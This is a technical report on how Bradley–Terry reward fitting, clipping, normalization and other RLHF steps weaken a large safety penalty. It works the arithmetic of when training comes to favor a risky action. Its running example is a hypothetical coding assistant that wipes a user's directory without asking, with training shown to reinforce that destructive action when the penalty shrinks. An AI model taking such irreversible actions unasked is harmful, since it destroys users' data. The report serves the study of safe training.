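# How reward normalization, clipping and preference losses shrink a large safety penalty in RLHF

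## What a large penalty is meant to do, and the steps it passes through

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training so that its outputs come closer to what people prefer. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, each answer receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. A developer who wants the model never to produce a certain kind of output, such as a command that deletes a user's files, can try to prevent it by giving such outputs a very low score. Ordinary answers might score between 0 and 1, and forbidden ones −1000. A forbidden output is a *violation*, and the *penalty magnitude* is the difference between its score and that of an ordinary output.

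A penalty of −1000 rarely reaches the model's weights at full size. Most training pipelines rescale, cap or average the scores several times before updating the weights. Developers usually add these steps to keep training stable, without considering how they affect prohibitions.

### From a sampled answer to a changed model

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, divide the standard pipeline into three phases. The model first learns to imitate answers written by people. Next, the trainer fits a *reward model*, a second network that predicts a score for any answer, to human judgments about which of two answers is better. In the last phase reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model in this phase is the *policy*, which means a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A frozen copy from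 before the phase, the *reference model*, serves as an anchor, and the training objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where r(x, y) is the score of output y for prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets the price of moving.

The reinforcement learning phase is a loop. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the optimizer takes a small step, often over thousands of batches. Each sampled answer changes the weights in proportion to

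A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The first factor, the *advantage* A, is the score minus a baseline, such as the average score of other answers. The second is the direction to move the weights to make answer y more probable. The update makes the answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative, and it is stronger when A is further from zero. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer reduces noise without changing the expected update.

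A large penalty can change size at seven points in this loop, roughly in this order:

1. **Fitting the reward model.** The usual fit assumes a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference of two scores. The comparisons record only which answer lost. A developer who wants −1000 itself has to add it by a separate rule.
2. **Clipping or reshaping rewards.** The trainer replaces scores outside a fixed range by the nearest end of the range, or passes all scores through a curve that flattens at both ends.
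3. **Normalizing.** The trainer subtracts the mean of a set of scores and divides by their standard deviation. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 then yield the same advantages as scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, a loss of information that *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives as its reason for leaving the division out.
4. **Weighting.** Where safety is one reward among several, a coefficient multiplies it before or after normalization.
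5. **Ratio clipping.** Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, stops the push on a token once its probability has changed by a set fraction.
6. **Gradient clipping.** If the combined update for a batch exceeds a maximum length, the trainer shortens it to that length.
7. **The optimizer.** Adam, the standard choice, divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients.

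Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives take a more direct route, training the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or newly sampled answers. Points 2, 3 and 5 no longer apply, and a flattening curve inside the loss function limits the penalty's effect instead. These methods are attractive partly because they need less memory and computation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that safety-constrained RLHF requires training three models, which takes a lot of both.

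### The push on a single output

Without any of these operations, the effect of a penalty follows from a short calculation. Suppose that one possible output has probability p and earns −P, while every other output earns 0. The policy assigns each output a number called a *logit*, and the probability of the output is proportional to the exponential of its logit. (A language model really does this token by token, but many implementations treat a whole answer as one action, and the arithmetic is shorter that way.)

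When sampling produces the bad output, the update to its logit is −P times the slope of log p with respect to that logit, which is 1 − p. This happens with probability p. The other outputs earn 0 and contribute nothing. The expected push on the logit is therefore

−P · p · (1 − p)

The result agrees with a lemma in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026). By that lemma, the expected update to an output's logit, for policies of this form, equals the output's probability times its advantage. Here the average reward is −Pp, so the bad output's advantage is −P + Pp, or −P(1 − p).

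In this formula, the push is proportional to the penalty, so a penalty of 1000 pushes a hundred times as hard as a penalty of 10. But the push shrinks as the output becomes rare. A penalty of 1000 gives a push of 9.9 at p = 0.01 and about 0.1 at p = 0.0001, which is roughly what a penalty of 10 gives at p = 0.01. For small p, each step adds a roughly constant amount, proportional to P, to 1/p. A penalty ten times as large therefore brings the output to a given rarity in about a tenth of the steps, but no finite number of steps brings its probability to zero.

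The same fading occurs beyond this toy case. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves, for PPO as well, that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of its outputs have a small standard deviation, even if the average reward is poor. In the toy case, with its single bad output, the standard deviation is P·√(p(1 − p)), so a larger P delays the fading but doesn't prevent it.

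*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), on a model for emotional support conversations, finds a similar limit in the optimal policy. If a policy chooses strategies with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, the probability of unsafe strategies falls to zero only as the penalty goes to infinity. The paper therefore treats its penalty as a motivation for the design and claims no strict guarantee.

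### A risk that pays off 99 times in 100

The rest of this report uses one example. A prompt has two kinds of answer, safe and risky. A safe answer earns a reward of 0.5. A risky answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and −1000 with probability 0.01. For instance, a coding assistant might either ask before it clears out a directory or clear it out at once. Clearing it out at once is usually more convenient, but one time in a hundred it destroys something the user needed. The trainer can't tell beforehand which risky answers will be violations, so training can only move probability between the two kinds of answer.

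The expected reward of the risky kind is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1000 = 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, far below 0.5. With the full penalty in place, the expected update makes the risky kind less probable. With a penalty of P instead of 1000, the two kinds break even when

0.99 − 0.01 · P = 0.5, that is, P = 49

If the penalty shrinks below 49, training makes the risky kind more probable instead of less. For example, if some step turns the −1000 into −10, the risky kind earns 0.89 on average and becomes more probable. So the penalty can lose 95 per cent of its size and still deter, but a little more shrinkage removes the deterrent. This holds only for shrinkage that affects the −1000 more than the other rewards, because dividing all three rewards by the same constant doesn't change which kind earns more on average.

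The break-even point depends heavily on how likely the violation is. If v is that chance and the other two rewards stay at 1 and 0.5, the break-even penalty is (0.5 − v)/v:

| Chance that a risky answer is a violation | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| certain | any reward below 0.5 deters |
| 1 in 2 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 49 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 499 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,999 |

In the top row, the output is certain to be a violation and a violation always scores below the alternative, so the sign of the penalty is enough. A penalty of −1 leads to the same preference as −1000, and the size affects only how fast training moves and how strongly it counteracts the pull toward the reference model. When the chance of a violation is one in two or lower, the size of the penalty determines the preference. With a penalty of −1, the risky kind in the running example would average 0.98, and training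 would favor it. Even a penalty of −1000 is too small to deter violations rarer than about 1 in 2,000.

A large penalty is meant to ensure that a violation *always* loses. If the penalty is one term in a sum, a sufficiently helpful violation can still score higher than a compliant response, even when it is clearly a violation.

Research on reinforcement learning for control has studied how large a penalty must be to make a policy safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for deterministic systems with bounded rewards, every penalty above some finite size makes the best controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that produces a safe policy. These results concern the best policy under given rewards and do not cover training procedures that alter those rewards.

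### Three aims behind one number

A developer may write −1000 only to make violations rank last. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, describes a penalty of this kind, meant to stop answers that mix languages. The reward model's scores had no lower bound, so no fixed number was sure to be the lowest. The trainers therefore gave each offending answer the lowest score in the batch minus 10. For this purpose, the size of the penalty hardly matters as long as it preserves the order. In the running example, any violation reward below 0.5 already ranks violations last, but ranking them last does not by itself discourage the risky kind.

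A stronger requirement is that no gain ever outweighs a violation. No penalty can guarantee this if rewards are unbounded, because some reward may always be large enough to outweigh the penalty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) therefore replaces the single combined score with separate estimates of reward and expected violations. Its agent first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then compares rewards only among those. In the running example, such an agent would choose the safe answer no matter how rare violations were.

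When gains are bounded, a large penalty can come close to the same result. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained simulated robots to follow paths that deliberately led out of the safe region, so the reward for accurate tracking encouraged violations. On a lane-keeping task, training with a low penalty produced safe behavior in 1.8 per cent of episodes, and training with a high penalty produced it in all of them. On a harder task with a flying quadrotor, the figures were 47.3 and 99.9 per cent. The high penalty also made the lane-keeping robot more cautious, raising its average sideways error from 0.53 to 1.11 meters. These results come from robot control rather than language modeling, but they show that a large penalty can make behavior much safer when enough of it reaches the learner.

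The third possible aim is a ceiling on how often violations happen. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains a separate cost model for harmfulness and maximizes reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. If a violation costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would let the policy in the running example give the risky answer one time in a hundred. The developer chooses the ceiling, and the algorithm determines the size of the penalty.

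With graded costs, however, an average can hide rare, severe outcomes. An output of cost 10 that occurs once in a hundred times adds as much to the expected cost as an output of cost 1000 that occurs once in ten thousand. Chittepu and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model, and can put extra weight on the worst outcomes. Constraints are also not always more reliable than penalties. In the lane-keeping test of Yun and colleagues, two standard constrained algorithms kept only 30.0 and 64.2 per cent of episodes safe, well below the result for the plain large penalty.

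### Why training bounds its signals at all

A penalty of −1000 is hard to train on at full size because training works from samples. The rewards of the risky kind of answer have a mean of −9.01 and a standard deviation of almost 100. A batch of 128 risky answers has a 28 per cent chance of containing no violation, in which case every answer earns 1 and the update favors the risk. In the remaining batches, one violation outweighs all the other answers together. The average update over many batches discourages the risk, but a single update can be large enough to damage the model before the average has any effect. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that large penalty coefficients amplify the variance of the gradient and can make the policy overly conservative.

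The damage also spreads to outputs that nobody meant to penalize, because the same weights produce all of them. Zabounidis and colleagues studied this in game-playing agents. Descending a staircase, for example, is invalid almost everywhere, and training against it in those places also lowered its probability at the staircase, where it was the right move. In their analysis, this probability falls exponentially with the accumulated updates, and each update is proportional to the size of the negative advantage.

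Trainers of language models mostly bound rewards because the reward model is noisy. In *Nemotron-Cascade*'s experiments with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the best checkpoint before training collapsed came at step 550. With rewards normalized within each group and squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, it came at step 950. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without this step or the other stabilizing measures, and the results were comparable or slightly better. A developer with a reliable reward model may therefore need less bounding.

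A deliberate penalty causes a related problem even when the scores are accurate. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which studies image generators, argues that without normalization, unsafe prompts would dominate the gradient and cause over-correction. The variant trained with a penalty but no positive reward had the lowest unsafe score of all the paper's variants, but it produced degenerate images that matched no prompt.

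Massiani and colleagues' theorem allows arbitrarily large penalties, but they expect the smallest sufficient one to work best in practice, since very large penalties can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. In the running example, that is a penalty slightly above 49. Even that penalty fits into a reward range from −1 to 1 only if the ordinary rewards shrink with it.

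## Fitting a reward model from comparisons

In most pipelines nobody types a score of −1000 into the reward model, because the trainer fits its scores to annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that annotators prefer answer w to answer l is

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r_w − r_l), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns a difference of scores into a probability. It gives 0.5 for a difference of zero and approaches 1 or 0 as the difference grows in either direction. The difference d = r_w − r_l is the *margin*. For each pair in which annotators preferred w, the trainer minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss

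−log σ(r_w − r_l)

This loss is close to zero when the preferred answer already scores much higher, and it grows when the preferred answer scores lower.

### No score means "forbidden"

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, therefore claim only that such training approximates the true reward up to an additive constant. Most datasets only compare answers to the same prompt, so this constant can be different for every prompt. A score of −3 may belong to a violation on one prompt and to a good answer on another.

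The loss also requires a winner in every pair, even when both answers are violations. Suppose a coding assistant produces two commands that both wipe the user's home directory, and one also prints a tidy log. An annotator who has to choose will probably pick the one with the log, and training then raises its score relative to the other. The loss would be calculated the same way if both commands were excellent, so the reward model can learn that both are bad only from further comparisons in which each loses to an acceptable answer.

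Comparisons across prompts would remove some of this freedom. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, and argue on theoretical grounds that comparing answers across prompts works better. If annotators made enough of these comparisons, only a single constant would remain undetermined for the whole dataset. Someone would still have to decide the lowest reward that counts as acceptable.

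Pairwise labels alone don't establish whether either answer is acceptable. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a loss that adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss, which push the rewards of all preferred answers above zero and those of all rejected answers below zero. The resulting reward models were consistently less accurate than plain Bradley–Terry models. When both answers in a pair are violations, this loss would push the preferred one above zero, where the good answers are.

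### Agreement and severity

The size of a fitted margin does have a meaning. Suppose that many annotators compare the same two answers and a share p of them prefers the first. The average loss is

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, that is, at

d = log(p / (1 − p))

The best margin is therefore the log-odds of agreement, which is 1.1 when 75 per cent of annotators agree, 4.6 when 99 per cent agree, and 6.9 when 99.9 per cent agree.

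This formula does not account for how serious a fault is. Nearly everyone prefers a sentence without a typo to the same sentence with one, and a refusal to a lethal instruction. If 99 per cent agree in both cases, both margins are 4.6. Sun and colleagues state an assumption that leads to this result: each annotator perceives an answer's true value plus a personal bias, and the differences between these biases follow a standard logistic distribution. The unit of reward is therefore a unit of annotator disagreement, and annotators may disagree as little about the typo as about the lethal instruction.

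On this scale, a gap of 1000 would mean one dissenting choice in about 10^434 comparisons. Even the break-even penalty of 49 from the running example, which puts a violation 49.5 below a safe answer, would mean one in about 3 × 10^21. No dataset is large enough to measure such rates. Reward-modeling data are sparse because each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers yield only N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model therefore has to pool similar answers, and "agreement" in practice means how consistently the labels favor the same kind of answer across similar pairs.

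What this does to the running example depends on whether the reward model can recognize a violation from its text. Suppose first that it can. Let g be the margin by which a harmless risky answer beats a safe one, and m the margin by which a safe answer beats a violation. Since one risky answer in a hundred is a violation, reinforcement learning favors the safe kind only if

0.01 · m > 0.99 · g, that is, m > 99 · g

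If 99 per cent of annotators prefer the safe answer to the violation, m is 4.6 and g must stay below 0.046. This means that no more than 51.2 per cent can prefer the convenient answer to the cautious one. In the example, g is 0.5, which corresponds to 62 per cent preferring the convenient answer.

Now suppose that harmful and harmless deletions look alike because the damage depends on what was in the directory. The reward model must then give every risky answer the same score. If annotators always choose the answer that turned out better, they prefer the risky answer in 99 of 100 pairs. The fitted model scores the risky answer higher by log 99, or 4.6, whereas the intended rewards favor the safe answer by 9.51 on average. The fit has reversed the preference before reinforcement learning begins, and scaling the scores up afterward would strengthen the wrong preference. Annotators who knew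 the odds and judged the practice of deleting without asking might choose differently, so the instructions to annotators matter here at least as much as the loss.

This example also shows a limit to the claim by Sun and colleagues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers whose quality is visible, but not when training averages over outcomes and the size of the penalty determines which kind of answer training favors.

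### How the sigmoid flattens

The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the margin d has size 1 − σ(d). This is the pair's *gradient weight*, and it scales the update to the reward model's parameters that widens the margin.

| Current margin | Predicted agreement with the label | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.993 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
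| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

The weight never exceeds 1, even for a pair that the reward model ranks badly wrong. It shrinks toward zero as the model ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin, an effect called *saturation* of the sigmoid. At a margin of 10, a pair contributes about a ten-thousandth of what it contributes at zero.

When all labels agree, the log-odds formula gives an infinite margin, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Training never reaches it. If each step raised the margin directly by the gradient weight, a margin of 5 would take about 150 steps, a margin of 10 about 22,000, and a margin of 20 about 485 million. The pace differs in a real network because all pairs share the same parameters, but each additional unit of margin is still harder to gain than the last. The margin in a finished reward model therefore depends on when training stopped and on any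 regularization, meaning extra terms or rules that hold the scores down.

Label smoothing, one such rule, replaces the certain label with a probability below 1, which makes the best margin finite. With a label of 95 per cent, the best margin is 2.9 for both the typo and the lethal instruction.

### What else sets the gap

A trainer could simply let the margins of safety pairs grow. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that this makes other predictions fragile. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. Take two acceptable answers, A and B, that annotators have compared only with a forbidden answer F. If A beats F in 99 per cent of cases and F beats B in 2 per cent, the log-odds of A over B are 4.6 − 3.9 = 0.7, which makes A the favorite at 67 per cent. But this is a small difference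 between two large numbers. If training ends with 98.01 per cent instead of 99 for the first comparison, the prediction for A over B falls to 50 per cent. If it ends with 99.99 per cent, the prediction rises to 99.5. (The paper prints 96 per cent for this case, but its own formula gives 99.5.)

The two authors prove that this sensitivity can grow without bound as a preference approaches certainty, for a general class of models based on score differences that includes the sigmoid. By their formula for Bradley–Terry, the third preference changes more than ten times as fast as the first in only about 0.3 per cent of all possible combinations of two preferences. However, unanimous safety labels lie close to those combinations.

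To see whether a trained language model behaves this way, Xu and Kankanhalli built datasets of stated preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the first preference at 99 per cent, varied the second from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and left out the third comparison. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times on each dataset. The learned preferences often jumped from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some jumps occurred where the theory predicts none, which they tentatively attribute to existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimization. The experiment supports the general worry more than the exact formula, and it didn't test a reward model. They conclude that a trainer can model strong preferences and accept less robustness, or weaken the preferences and gain some robustness. They consider modeling strong preferences reasonable when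 the model is used only to suppress unsafe behavior in a limited domain.

The size of an update also depends on how differently the network represents the two answers. A reward model turns each answer into a long vector, its *representation*, and computes the score from that vector with a final linear layer. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the update for a pair is the gradient weight multiplied by a factor that grows with the distance between the two representations. On RewardBench, a collection of labeled pairs for testing reward models, the two answers were closest together in pairs from reasoning tasks, which received the weakest updates. They were much farther apart in safety pairs, which often set a refusal against a compliant answer. Among pairs with similar margins, those with more distant representations received larger updates.

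The distance between two responses doesn't measure severity either, so this effect helps prohibitions less than it seems to. In the running example, "shall I clear this directory?" and a deletion command are far apart, so that pair gets a strong update. Two deletion commands that differ only in the path, one harmless and one disastrous, are likely to be close together and get a weak update, even though a reward model has to learn from such pairs to recognize violations.

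Xie and colleagues correct for the distance by dividing each pair's loss by the ratio of its distance to a running average. They trained two small models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points across the four combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on safety pairs rose by 2.5 points in one combination, fell by 1.1 in another and barely changed in the other two. In one combination, they tried giving distant pairs extra weight instead, which raised safety accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered reasoning accuracy by 2.5. Label smoothing lowered average accuracy in both models on the one dataset where they tried it.

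Hong and colleagues start from the tendency of margins to grow without limit. They observed that the weights of the last layer kept roughly their initial length during training, while the representations of preferred and rejected answers moved ever farther apart. In their account, the growing spread in the lengths of these representations is the main reason why reward models fit their training data too closely. Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

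λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

With λ = 0.01, on an 8-billion-parameter model and 80,000 preference pairs, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, whose responses differ only subtly, rose from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4 to 81.9 per cent, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70. Safety accuracy hardly changed, from 95.9 to 96.0. In a separate test with smaller models, a policy trained against the regularized reward model kept improving, as scored by an independent reward model, while a policy trained against the plain one stopped improving about halfway.

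The penalty pushes every score in a batch equally, so it can't directly narrow the margin within a pair. The paper describes it as a restraint on extreme scores, with a gradient proportional to each answer's own score, but that description doesn't follow from the formula. Averaged over random batches, the penalty penalizes pairs whose average score is far from zero. This fixes the constant that could otherwise be added freely to each prompt's scores, but it doesn't help a prohibition, because it pulls the average for two violations toward the same value as the average for two good answers.

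### Labels that carry more than a winner

Annotators can also supply the missing magnitude themselves. They can grade how much better one answer is, rate each answer on a scale, or assign it to an ordered category such as "bad". In the harder version of the running example, in which the reward model can't tell violations from harmless deletions, these choices lead to very different fits:

| What the label contains | Fitted result for the two kinds of answer |
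|---|---|
| Winner only | Risky ahead by 4.6 |
| Winner, with the severity as a required margin | Risky ahead by 5.1 |
| Winner, with the severity as a weight on the loss | Safe ahead by 3.0 |
| A rating of each answer, on an unlimited scale | Safe ahead by 9.5 |
| A rating of each answer from 1 to 9 | Risky ahead, unless safe answers average above 8.92 |

A required margin changes the loss to −log σ(d − m), where d is the actual margin and m is the graded difference. The gradient weight is now 0.5 at d = m instead of at d = 0, so training keeps pushing d up until it exceeds m. If the reward model can recognize violations, this can in principle produce a gap of 1000. But if it can't, the required margin fails, because no pair's gradient weight can exceed 1. However large its m, the one pair with a disaster pushes too weakly toward the safe kind to outweigh the 99 other pairs.

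Multiplying the loss by the graded difference removes that ceiling. In the example, the 99 pairs that favor the risky answer have a weight of 0.5 each, 49.5 in total, and the single disaster has a weight of 1000.5. The weighted odds are about 20 to 1 for the safe kind, and their logarithm is 3.0. The preference now flips at the severity where the expected rewards are equal. This makes the fit noisier, because one label in a hundred determines the outcome and a mistake in that label could reverse it.

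Graded labels also cost more to collect, and the evidence on whether they help is mixed. Xie and colleagues tried both variants on their two models. The required margin lowered average accuracy by about one point in each, while the weighted loss raised it by 0.3 points in one and lowered it by 0.4 in the other. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models fitted noise in the grades. In *ChARM*, a paper on reward models for role-playing characters, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoid the expense by computing the margin from the model's own likelihoods for the two answers. This margin reflects the model's confidence that one answer is better, not how much harm the other would do.

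Rating single answers changes the problem more deeply, because ratings give the scale a fixed zero. A reward model trained to minimize the squared error between its score and the rating learns the average rating of answers that it can't tell apart. For the risky kind that average is −9.01, as the developer intended. But this result depends on a scale that goes down to −1000. On a scale from 1 to 9, a risky kind rated 9 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1 in the other averages 8.92, which is higher than a safe answer rated 8. Absolute ratings are also expensive, and annotators have to agree on what each number means.

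*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines comparisons with coarse absolute labels. Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, and training raises the probability that the preferred answer's rating exceeds the rejected one's. The absolute labels mark answers as "bad" (1 to 3), "normal" (4 to 6) or "good" (7 to 9). When both answers are bad, as with the two destructive commands, training still favors the preferred one but moves both toward the lowest three ratings.

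The results depended on the quality of the labels. For general data, an AI system assigned the categories and people made simple corrections. Adding these labels lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points at all four model sizes, but raised it by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of verifiable correctness. The paper suggests that label noise caused the uneven results. The method did better than both plain Bradley–Terry and Bradley–Terry with required margins when it was trained on 31,000 role-playing examples with finer, manual labels, mixed with as many unlabeled general ones. The lowest-scored of several answers was truly bad in 89.9 per cent of cases, against 86.0 for plain Bradley–Terry. The highest-scored answer was not bad in 59.3 per cent, against 54.3, so even the better reward model gave its top score to a bad answer about two times in five.

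Ordered categories can train a reward model to score an answer as bad, but not to score it a thousand times worse than another bad answer. Within the "bad" ratings, a clumsy reply and a lethal instruction can be at most two steps apart. Adding categories at the bottom would help only if someone also assigned them numerical values.

A developer can make that choice outside the comparison data by training a detector on safe-or-unsafe labels and subtracting 1000 whenever it flags a violation. (The cost model of Safe RLHF also uses such labels to fix its zero point.) The detector's errors then matter in proportion to the penalty. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, the expected reward of safe answers falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Missed violations matter less in the running example. If a missed violation scores 1, the same as a risky answer without a violation, the detector has to catch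 only about one violation in twenty to keep the expected reward of risky answers below that of safe ones.

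## Clipping and reshaping reward scores before training

A developer may assign a score of −1000 to every detected violation, but many trainers clip or reshape the scores before training on them so that no single score is very large in magnitude. This practice is older than RLHF and comes from training agents to play video games.

### Clipping in game-playing agents

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained agents on seven Atari games with very different score scales. During training, every positive reward became 1, every negative reward became −1, and zeros stayed the same. This limited the size of the errors the network learned from and made it easier to use one learning rate for all seven games. According to the paper, it also left the agent unable to distinguish a small reward from a large one. The 2015 version of the agent, called DQN, clipped rewards to the range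 from −1 to 1.

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1600, but clipping reduces both to 1. An agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that this happens to suit the design of many Atari games, so overall results tend to be good. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes the loss of information as aliasing, because the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1000, even when they come from very different game states. Researchers still use clipping. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports the raw game scores.

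The two versions of the rule have opposite effects on the running example. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 changes only the −1000, which becomes −1, so the risky kind of answer still has the higher average reward, at 0.98. The 2013 rule also changes the safe answer's reward to 1, so the risky kind has the lower average, 0.98 compared with 1. That rule removes both the size of the penalty and the extra reward for taking the risk.

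### PopArt: rescaling instead of clipping

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, set out to remove the clip without losing its benefits. DQN learns to predict the value of each action, meaning the sum of later rewards, by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and a target Y. Their method, PopArt, keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on

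(Y − μ) / σ

Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay exactly the same. Without this, one unusual target would shift the predictions for all other inputs.

PopArt updates μ and σ before it updates the network. This limits the damage from a sudden large target, because the target first inflates the σ that divides it. If β is the weight of the newest target in the running averages, the normalized target can never lie further from zero than

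√((1 − β) / β)

With β = 0.0001, the limit is 100 no matter how large the target is. A reward of −1000 after a long run of ordinary rewards would therefore enter the normalized update as no lower than −100. The network still learns to predict the penalty at its full size relative to other rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that PopArt is equivalent to a rule that passes the full error to the last layer and shrinks only the updates to the earlier layers.

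One experiment with PopArt resembles training with a rare penalty. A small network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into their numeric values, but every thousandth example had the answer 65,535. Plain training worked best with a step size small enough to keep the rare examples from doing harm, but at that size the network hardly improved on the common examples. With PopArt, the steps could be ten times as large, and the error was much lower.

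An agent with PopArt and no clipping matched or beat the clipped agent on 32 of 57 Atari games. The median difference was only 0.4 per cent in PopArt's favor, but the agents behaved differently. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the PopArt agent hunted ghosts, while the clipped agent valued them no more than pellets. In *Time Pilot*, the PopArt agent went straight for the valuable mothership, but earned fewer points in the long run than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to short planning horizons, since both agents considered only rewards within about a dozen seconds.

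Removing the clip without replacing it usually fails. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), where one agent played all 57 games, the agents without clipping or PopArt learned nothing on at least half of them. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests the effect of scale alone by multiplying all rewards in a simple catching game by 1000. A standard agent's score fell from 0.99 to 0.002, while the same agent with PopArt scored 0.996. When rewards were divided by 1000, both agents failed.

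These experiments show that a trainer can control the size of updates without making large and small rewards equal. They used games with frequent, reliable rewards, so they don't show that a language model would learn well from a rare reward of −1000.

### What RLHF trainers do with scores

A reward model's scores can drift during training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that under plain PPO the scores moved away from their original distribution and developed a long tail, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. Trainers commonly respond by normalizing each new score with a running mean and standard deviation, and sometimes clipping scores that are too far from the mean. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) states that most open-source PPO implementations for RLHF normalize the score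 this way before training on it.

The PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library doesn't whiten rewards by default and has no option to clip them, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation. It can subtract a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that doesn't end properly, but this is also off by default. TRL's trainer for GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, does rescale rewards by default. According to Mintlify's *grpo trainer* page, it normalizes them within each prompt's group, and users can instead normalize across the whole batch or turn scaling off.

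When a program checks the answers, the scores often need no clipping or reshaping. *VinePPO* (2024) gave correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0, and did not alter these rewards because they were already in a well-defined range. It still normalized the advantages calculated from them.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a reward that gives safety priority before rescaling. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with scores between 0 and 1. It used only the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to provoke unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15, and only the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then converted the chosen score s to log(s / (1 − s)), which undoes the sigmoid, and whitened the result. Meta says it did this for stability and to balance the reward properly with the KL penalty.

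This rule stops helpfulness from making up for a very low safety score, but it does not guarantee that the unsafe answer ranks last. An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets −1.8 before whitening, while a harmless but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.1 gets −2.2. The penalty is also modest, since a violation would need a safety score of about 5 × 10^−22 to get the −49 that the running example needs.

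The threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set, so it missed 45 per cent of the unsafe answers. A missed answer to an untagged prompt would be scored on helpfulness alone. If a detector in the running example missed violations at that rate and each missed violation scored 1, the break-even penalty would rise from 49 to about 90.

### Four transforms compared

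Clipping is the crudest way to bound a score. A smooth curve can do the same and still preserve the order of all scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose the sigmoid

σ(r − r_ref)

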